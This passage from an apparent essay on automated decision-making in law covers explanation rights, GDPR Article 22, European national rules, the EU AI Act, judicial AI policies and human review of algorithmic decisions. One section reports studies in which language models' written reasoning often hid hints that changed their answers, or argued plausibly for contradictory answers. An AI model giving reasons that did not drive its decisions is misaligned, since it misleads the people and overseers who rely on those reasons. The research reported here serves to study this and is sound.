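A risk score resembles that report. The judge usually can't check it, it is likely to influence her, and the person it describes sees only the result. Neither case involved software, so the comparison is an inference, not settled law. Article 6 also requires courts to give reasons. They needn't answer every argument, but they must address any that could decide the case. A program with fixed inputs can't address an argument its developers didn't anticipate.

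### What counts as a reason

A rule-based program can print its steps, as the British Nationality Act program did when a user typed "how". If the housing program refuses a claimant because her income is over the limit, the printed step is both the cause of the refusal and its legal ground.

An accurate list of the weights behind a score may do nothing to justify it. Tasioulas mentions a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, largely by checking for snow. A full explanation would show that its answers, though mostly right, relied on the wrong evidence. The list is still useful, because a claimant who learns from it that her postcode lowered her score has found her best argument against the score.

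In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered what sort of explanation people can demand for an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment indicated that she might not pay. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by its Article 22. The court ruled that the agency had to explain, briefly and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her right to an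 explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

The Houston judge was concerned with explanations that let a teacher's expert recalculate a score, which requires the formula and the data. A phone customer instead wants an explanation that tells her whether she has anything to dispute. A person challenging an important decision may need both kinds of explanation.

The "what if" explanation also has a weakness, because a score with many inputs has many possible answers. The housing claimant who scored 0.30 might have passed the cut-off with a different postcode, or with €300 less income. An agency could truthfully tell her only about the income, and she would never learn about the postcode. The court's requirement to explain the principles *actually applied* gives her some protection, if a regulator enforces it.

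### Does the opinion explain the decision?

A language model can write a reasoned opinion that reads like a judge's, citing the statute and discussing the claimant's file, but nothing guarantees that this reasoning produced the result.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it about 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. In a benefit claim, the hint might be a note in the file that another official had already refused the claimant.

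A second study, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, tested models without planting hints. It used pairs of opposite questions in separate conversations, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13 percent for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not mention most of its hints in the other study, so an agency that checked only for contradictions would miss the problem.

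Both studies used quiz questions and models that now have successors, so the percentages may not hold for current systems or for legal decisions. Suttle and Lillis's experiment gives related evidence from real legal disputes. Some of the models' results changed with the order of the arguments, which no court would accept as a reason for a decision. In the lecture that the University of Chicago Law School reported, Posner said the first of three obstacles to replacing judges is that models produce plausible legal arguments, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

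An agency can, however, test the reasons a model gives. It can delete the note about the earlier refusal, run the case again a hundred times and count how often the result changes, which nobody can do with a judge. The claimant would benefit only if she or her lawyer could order such a test, because she is the one who suspects that the note mattered.

### Is a persuasive opinion enough?

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh asks a program only to give reasons that support its decision, not to explain why it reached that decision. His AI judge would write the best argument for each possible result and choose the most persuasive one. In his test, a panel of experts would compare its opinions with those of perhaps ten ordinary judges, without knowing which author was the machine.

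Volokh imagines two such programs. Judge Hal follows legal rules that people have programmed into it, and Judge Robby generates millions of opinions and screens them against the precedents. If the panel found Robby's opinions more persuasive, Volokh would choose Robby, even though Hal is the one programmed to follow the rules, because he judges rule-following by its results.

He also thinks it is unfair to demand true reasons from machines when human judges don't give them. A judge often can't say why she believed one witness over another. She reacts first and then looks for a justification. The war crimes experiment supports his view, since the general's character swayed the judges' votes and none of them wrote that it had. Busy judges also decide many motions in one line with no reasons. A program could write an opinion every time, which would be a real improvement for a litigant who would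 otherwise get one line.

Tasioulas calls a justification that played no part in the decision "fool's gold". His objection is partly practical, since reasons let the losing party check whether the decision followed the law and let others know what to expect. If the stated reason did not cause the decision, a higher court can correct that reason while the real cause goes on affecting later cases. He concedes that judges rationalise too, but argues that a human judge can at least be guided by the law and answer for the result, so people can reasonably hope for this and criticise judges who fall short.

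This reply is stronger against some machines than others. Tasioulas was thinking mainly of systems that find statistical patterns in past cases. GPT-5's choice of law in the car accident experiment changed with the court's rule, which suggests that the rule had some influence. If further tests confirmed this, the objection that a model's reasons have no effect on its decisions would be much weaker. His other objection, that nobody takes responsibility for the decision as a judge does, would still apply.

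Another weakness of Volokh's test is that a persuasive opinion can be wrong. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study showed that the same model can write sound opinions for opposite sides of a dispute. Volokh's expert panel would have some protection because it would see rival opinions on the same case, but the litigant gets only one. Courts could reduce the problem by publishing how often repeated runs agreed, or by having a judge decide cases where the runs disagreed.

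Tasioulas allows that in some areas a machine's accuracy and speed might outweigh what is lost. But the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that giving reasons is part of what makes a decision judicial, in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). On this view, a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification specific to the case and can defend it. A statistical system can't provide such a justification, however accurate it is overall, because its outputs are correlations.

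That last step works well against a risk score, which contains nothing specific to the defendant except his inputs, but less well against a language model's opinion, which may discuss his circumstances in more detail than a busy judge would. For such models, De Oliveira's case depends on requiring a human author. If the only purpose of procedure is to prevent errors, that requirement needs evidence that human authors make fewer of them, and the evidence is mixed. The requirement makes more sense if the state owes people an answer, because the answer has to come from somebody who is responsible for it.

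Some of the people subject to these decisions seem to hold the second view. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who has worked with criminal offenders and reports that they prefer a human judge even when they know that an algorithm might make fewer mistakes. Dhami would choose the algorithm. Volokh would start by trying AI judges in private arbitration, where both sides can agree to one in advance. Someone whose only income is a welfare payment has no such choice, because only one agency can pay it.

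## Where does the law require a human decision, and does human review work?

Companies can agree in advance to let a machine settle their disputes, but for a benefit claimant, the law determines which decisions the agency can automate. Several European countries let programs decide cases without a person, and some restrict programs that learn from data more tightly than programs that apply rules people have written. Most also guarantee that a person will review the case if the claimant asks. How well this review works depends on whether the reviewer corrects wrong decisions and leaves right ones unchanged.

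### Programs that revise their own rules

In 2018 French legislators allowed agencies to base more kinds of decisions on an algorithm alone. Opponents challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which checks French statutes against the constitution. They argued that agencies would stop assessing individual cases, and that a learning algorithm could change its own rules until even the agency did not know which rule a decision was based on.

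The Council upheld the law on 12 June 2018. It reasoned that the law allowed an algorithm to assess someone's situation only by rules and criteria that the agency had defined in advance, and only within existing law. It also relied on three conditions:

- The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the agency must explain the algorithm's main features on request.
- The person must be able to ask the agency to reconsider, and the agency can't rely on the algorithm alone when it does so.
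- The algorithm must not use sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

If a protected secret prevents the agency from explaining how an algorithm works, the agency can't base a decision on the algorithm alone. This would rule out relying solely on a formula as secret as the one in COMPAS.

The Council also held that an agency must control its algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail to the person affected how the algorithm handled her case. A learning algorithm that can revise the rules it applies therefore can't be the sole basis for a decision unless the agency checks and approves the revisions.

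This is narrower than a ban on machine learning. The statistical model in the housing benefit example keeps the same weights until somebody retrains it, so it doesn't revise itself. It would be harder to reconcile with the requirement that the agency define the criteria in advance, because nobody at the agency decided that a claimant's postcode should count against her. A language model that an agency rents from a developer is a harder case, because the model can change while keeping the same name, as GPT-5.4 did, and the agency can't approve a change it doesn't know about.

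In *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, a comparison of national laws on automated decision-making (ADM), Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025) note that the French emphasis on human control can be read as quite restrictive.

### Discretion in Germany

Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, has been in force since January 2017. An agency may issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and there is "weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum" (neither discretion nor a margin of assessment). The test depends on the kind of decision, whatever kind of program the agency uses. Discretion is freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, for example whether to waive a repayment. A margin of assessment is the latitude that courts leave an agency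 in judging whether a condition is met, as when examiners grade a paper.

The test in section 35a doesn't match the distinction between rules and standards. German courts usually decide for themselves what a vague statutory term means, rather than accept the agency's reading, so such a term often gives the agency no margin. Read literally, the section could then let software apply a standard, and could also let a learned model decide. Mäntylä and colleagues point out that a German system may learn from data and change its own process, which makes it harder to predict.

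Much therefore depends on the second law that must authorise each use. One such law, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern), lets public broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices without human involvement, again only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment. The fee is a flat monthly charge on each home, so there is usually little to judge.

German law also has rules meant to keep agencies from overlooking facts that a form leaves out. A bill in the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg copied section 35a and added that an agency using automatic means must consider any important facts the person supplies that the automatic process would miss. Ludwigs and Velling note in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* that the federal Act contains a similar clarification. Under such a rule, if a housing claimant wrote that €20 of her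 recorded pay was a travel refund, the agency would have to consider it.

Germany may soon amend Section 35a. The government adopted a plan for modernising the state, the *Modernisierungsagenda für Staat und Verwaltung (Bund)* (Bundesregierung, 2025), and the trade association Bitkom welcomed its promise of a legal basis for fully automated decisions. In a June progress report, the government said it aimed to put a bill amending the Administrative Procedure Act before the cabinet in the last quarter of the year (Bundesregierung, 2026). Austria, where a person has had to approve each administrative decision, is considering a similar change. A draft on the Austrian parliament's website would allow agencies to issue fully automated written decisions (Österreichisches Parlament).

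### Finland's named officials

Finland has a stricter test. In 2023, its parliament added a chapter on automatic decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act; the text is in Finlex's *Administrative law* (2003). Under section 53e, an authority may decide a matter automatically only if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The program must follow processing rules that people drew up beforehand from the law, so a learned model can't make the final decision. The legal scholar Markku Suksi, whom Mäntylä and colleagues cite, thinks agencies may still use one to assist.

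KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) describes how the agency applies these rules in its own work. The centre runs systems for the Finnish employment services, and in October 2024 it decided to automate the statements on which unemployment benefit depends. The automation uses only rule-based logic. If a jobseeker chooses to submit a statement when given a chance to be heard, the program passes it to an official. For at least five years after a case closes, the agency must be able to show which rules decided it and where an official took part. Danielle Citron called for a similar record in 2008.

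The Finnish test still lets an agency automate decisions where the legislation is open to interpretation, provided the agency has a settled practice of deciding cases with certain features in the same way, according to the KEHA Centre's summary of the government's explanation of the law. But that practice may be wrong, as it was when the officials in the housing example refused everyone with a lodger. An automated system would then repeat the mistake without exception until someone challenged it.

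The law therefore relies heavily on people challenging automatic decisions. Unless the authority has granted what a person asked for, she must be able to ask it, free of charge, to correct any part of an automatic decision, and a program generally can't decide that request. Under a special exception in force since January 2024, Finnish Customs' software may approve a request for review that contains a new claim or new evidence, but an official must make any adverse decision. A jobseeker can't appeal against an employment statement. She has to ask the employment authority to reconsider it, or appeal against the benefit decision that follows from it.

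Finland also dealt with Tasioulas's objection to automated judging that a system's designers bear only diffuse responsibility for its results. The Finnish constitution makes each civil servant individually liable for official acts. Mäntylä and colleagues recount that, before the 2023 law, the immigration service proposed making a single manager liable for automatic decisions, and a parliamentary committee rejected this as formal and artificial. The law now requires agencies to document who prepared and approved the rules and who checks their quality. Other staff and contractors who do this work carry the same criminal liability as civil servants.

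In Hungary, an automatic decision takes at most 24 hours, a summary procedure eight days and a full procedure 60 days. An applicant cannot appeal an automatic decision, but she has five days to ask the authority to examine her application again in the full procedure. Automatic decisions are allowed only in cases with no opposing party, since a program that decided between two parties would have to weigh their competing evidence.

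### When a score counts as a decision

These national laws operate within Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to companies as well as agencies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Finland wrote its 2023 law to satisfy the third exception.

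The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole. A lender could buy a score from another company, have an employee press the button that refuses the loan, and say that a person decided. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

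The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The Court of Justice also noted that the applicant would otherwise have nobody to question, because SCHUFA would say it had decided nothing and the lender couldn't explain a formula it had never seen. The 2025 ruling about the woman refused a mobile phone contract builds on this one.

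The SCHUFA ruling shifts attention from officials' formal power to overrule a score to what they actually do. Suppose benefit officials may overrule a risk score but refuse 98 of every 100 people with a low one. A court could well find that they draw strongly on the score. If they refused 60, the answer would be less clear, because the ruling set no percentage. The refusal rate alone doesn't prove that officials relied on the score, because if all 98 people were ineligible, officials who never saw it would have refused them too. An agency can test whether the score affects decisions by having some officials decide without it, as in the experiments on judges.

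Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but in February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its general protection against automated decisions. The new rules depend on whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Organisations may now generally make decisions without it, though decisions using sensitive data remain tightly restricted. When they do, they must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

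Quebec has had a similar approach since September 2023. A public body that makes a decision by automated processing alone must tell the person so. If she asks, it must also tell her which personal information it used and the main factors behind the decision. She must be able to give her observations to an employee who can review the decision.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if courts use them to help research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to the facts. The same classification covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution and systems that agencies use to assess eligibility for essential public benefits. It does not cover purely administrative uses, such as removing names from published judgments. The Act's preamble says that AI may support a judge but that the final decision must remain a human activity.

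A high-risk system must be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act lists automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer, as something overseers should stay aware of. The developer must make this oversight possible, and the court or agency must assign competent people to do it.

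These duties were originally due to apply to courts and benefit agencies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that developers needed were late. The same package would replace the right in Article 22 of the GDPR not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed.

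The Act also distinguishes written rules from learned ones. Its preamble excludes software that only applies rules defined by people alone. Robodebt and MiDAS both applied simple written rules, so similar schemes in Europe would probably fall outside the Act. Lawmakers have good reason to worry about models that nobody can explain, but these two schemes show that an easily explained program can also do great harm if nobody outside the agency is told what it does. The French conditions cover both coded rules and learned models, and would have helped Robodebt's victims more than the Act.

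### Courts and arbitrators in 2026

Courts have mostly kept the decision itself for judges. In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which describes the judges' approach as "cautious but positive". They will adopt AI to support but not replace judicial decisions, subject to strict safeguards and testing. India's Kerala High Court issued a stricter policy for its district courts in July 2025, which forbids judges to use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment and requires courts to record each use of an AI tool.

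Sir Geoffrey Vos heads civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls. In his June 2026 speech *AI in Arbitration*, he said AI would inevitably become the decision-maker in some fields because its decisions would be reliable, cheaper and quicker. His example is a personal injury claim in which the parties want only an assessment of damages, which AI could give them within minutes. He thinks many businesses would prefer that to a reliable human decision that arrives years later at great expense.

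He named three obstacles. An AI probably can't be the independent and impartial tribunal that Article 6 of the European Convention requires, though he acknowledged that others disagree. Regardless, the right to a human judge is so deeply embedded in the British constitution that only legislation could change it, and legislators would have to decide whether to keep a final human appeal in every case. Somebody also still has to build models for particular kinds of dispute and test them for reliability and bias.

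Vos expects AI to help resolve small disputes at first instance, but thinks that depriving people of a final human decision on their legal rights would raise fundamental questions about the rule of law. The amount in dispute is only a rough guide to what a litigant stands to lose. A claim for €300 may be trivial to a company and a month's food to the person on the other side. The U.S. Supreme Court looked at the welfare recipient's situation in *Goldberg v. Kelly* for this reason. An appeal to a human judge also helps only people who have the time and money to bring one.

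In arbitration the parties choose their procedure, so Vos sees little objection to using a machine if they want one. In December 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. The program evaluates the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the reasoning before issuing the award. Vos doubts that caution will hold back arbitration by machine alone, since "money will probably prevail". He is more concerned about what happens when such an arbitration goes wrong. A losing party in England could try to show that the award was obtained in a way contrary to public policy, but nobody yet knows how a court would apply that test to a machine.

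Vos's argument from choice is strongest for two construction firms with lawyers and weaker for a customer who accepted an arbitration clause by ticking a box. He also mentions the 60 million people a year who let eBay settle their disputes within 24 hours, and he doubts that humans decide these disputes. But a buyer who dislikes the outcome of a dispute over a pair of shoes has lost little, and her acceptance isn't good evidence that people would accept the same process for a pension.

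If a judge secretly lets AI decide a case, the losing party has few remedies. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, decided in Nevada in August 2026, a litigant sued a state judge, claiming that she had relied wholly on AI to rule against him. He argued that a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act, so judges' immunity from lawsuits should not apply. The federal court rejected this argument, holding that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that judges are immune even when they act wrongly or maliciously. It didn't decide whether the allegation was true.

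As Volokh explained on his blog at Reason, the litigant could still raise the objection on appeal in the state courts or in disciplinary proceedings. He would need evidence to do so. A fabricated citation might reveal that the judge used a model, but a competent opinion written by a model looks much like one written by a person. A duty to record each use, such as Kerala's, would at least create a record that the litigant could request.

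### Pakistan's JudgeGPT

Most courts that use AI give it to judges as an assistant, and one large experiment has tested this. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 Pakistani courts, about half of the country's trial judges, into three groups. The first got JudgeGPT, a language model tool that draws on Pakistan's statutes and court rulings, and training in how to use it for judicial work. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third got only the general course.

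Judges with the specific training used the tool about four times as much as those with the general course. They also asked it more often to improve or summarise text and less often to answer open legal questions, where a false answer is harder to spot.

Mehmood and colleagues then compared court records across districts and found that districts with more of the specially trained judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, this came to 1,848 extra cases a year, or 6.3 percent above the average. Appeals fell slightly, so the faster pace doesn't seem to have reduced quality. The researchers estimate that every dollar spent on the tool saved the courts about $38.50, or at least $10 under more cautious assumptions.

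The result is encouraging about delay, a serious injustice in a country with 2.26 million pending cases and fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people. It is much weaker evidence about whether the judges decided correctly, because no independent lawyers decided the same cases again. An appeal depends on whether the losing party notices a mistake and can pay to challenge it, and a better-written judgment may discourage an appeal whether or not it is right. The researchers also checked the quality of the writing, partly with another language model whose ratings experts had validated. But good writing doesn't establish that a decision is legally correct, since language models have written sound opinions for both sides of the same dispute.

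The experiment also didn't test whether judges catch a machine's mistakes. The judges were free to ignore JudgeGPT, and mostly used it on work they had begun themselves. An official who has to approve a finished decision is in a position closer to that of judges who are given a risk score.

### What judges do with a score

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied such judges in Virginia. The state's legislature wanted to keep out of prison the quarter of prison-bound drug and property offenders who were least likely to reoffend. From 2002, judges throughout the state received a points score for each eligible offender, and a recommendation for an alternative to prison if the score was below a cut-off. Judges could ignore the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it, who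 were almost identical except for the recommendation, and compared sentencing before and after judges began receiving the scores.

The scores led judges to give longer sentences than before to offenders with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and over time the judges seemed to return to their earlier habits.

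Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient to young offenders, whom the score rated as especially risky. This leniency was a mistake as a forecast, since young people do reoffend more, but it may have been right as sentencing, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for lighter punishment. The judges were pursuing several purposes of sentencing, and the score measured only one. A study that counted only reoffending would record each of these decisions as an error.

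The Dane County bail trial described earlier makes cause and effect clearer, because chance determined whether the judge saw the score. In an earlier analysis of the trial, published in 2023, Kosuke Imai and colleagues examined whether the score made the judge stricter towards people who would otherwise have offended and more lenient towards people who wouldn't. Nobody can observe this directly, because each defendant gets only one decision. They estimated it by comparing defendants with similar records who had received different decisions, assuming that the files contained all the important information the judge had.

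Seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It appeared to help the judge avoid needlessly harsh decisions for women and to make decisions stricter for men it rated as risky. This would have widened the difference in treatment between men and women. The researchers found little effect on differences by race. The results are suggestive and come from one county, and the assumption about missing information is a strong one because the judge sees the defendant in court.

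### When a second look helps

People who oversee a system can correct its mistakes, approve them, or introduce new ones. Which of these matters most depends on how good the system is.

Suppose a program decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer checks every file, corrects 60 percent of the wrong decisions and mistakenly changes 5 percent of the right ones. She fixes 60 errors and creates 45, so reviewing all 1,000 files reduces the errors from 100 to 85. If the program gets 20 wrong instead, the same reviewer fixes 12 and creates 49, which raises the errors from 20 to 57. At these rates, checking every file reduces errors only if the program gets more than about 7.7 percent of claims wrong.

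Only one in ten of the bail judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied improved on the algorithm by overriding it. A law that requires only "human oversight" doesn't ensure that reviewers have that ability.

A reviewer does better, with no more skill, if she sees only the cases that claimants bring to her. If 30 people complain about the better program and 15 of them are right, then at the same rates she fixes nine errors and creates about one, which leaves 12 errors instead of 20. The improvement comes from the mix of cases, because half of the decisions she sees are wrong, compared with 2 percent of all decisions. Claimants may also tell her what the mistake is, which raises the share she catches. Idaho's reviewers, who saw only contested budgets, increased most of them. This is a reason to prefer the Finnish rule, under which an official handles every request for correction, to a rule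 that has an official glance at every decision.

But a review that depends on complaints misses people who don't complain, including those who learn of the decision too late, as many did in Michigan. An agency can partly make up for this by having officials decide a random sample of the unchallenged cases afresh, without seeing the program's answer. The sample would also let the agency estimate the program's error rate, which it needs to judge whether further checking would do good or harm.

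Staff who approve a machine's findings can also be wrong very often, as they were in Michigan. A reviewer is likely to defer when she has only the file the program used, when she has little time, or when she must explain a disagreement but not an agreement. An agency can change each of these conditions, for example by letting the claimant add evidence, as the German rule on individual facts requires, and by making officials give reasons for approving a refusal as well as for overturning one.

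The reviewer also needs the power to change the result, which Idaho's hearing officers lacked. Australia's tribunals could cancel a Robodebt debt, but they couldn't stop the software from raising more. Correcting a faulty rule requires someone who can see many cases at once and order the agency to change the code. Finland assigns that work to officials, named in advance, who must monitor the quality of automatic decisions and handle errors, so that a claimant can still take a complaint to someone after her own case is closed.
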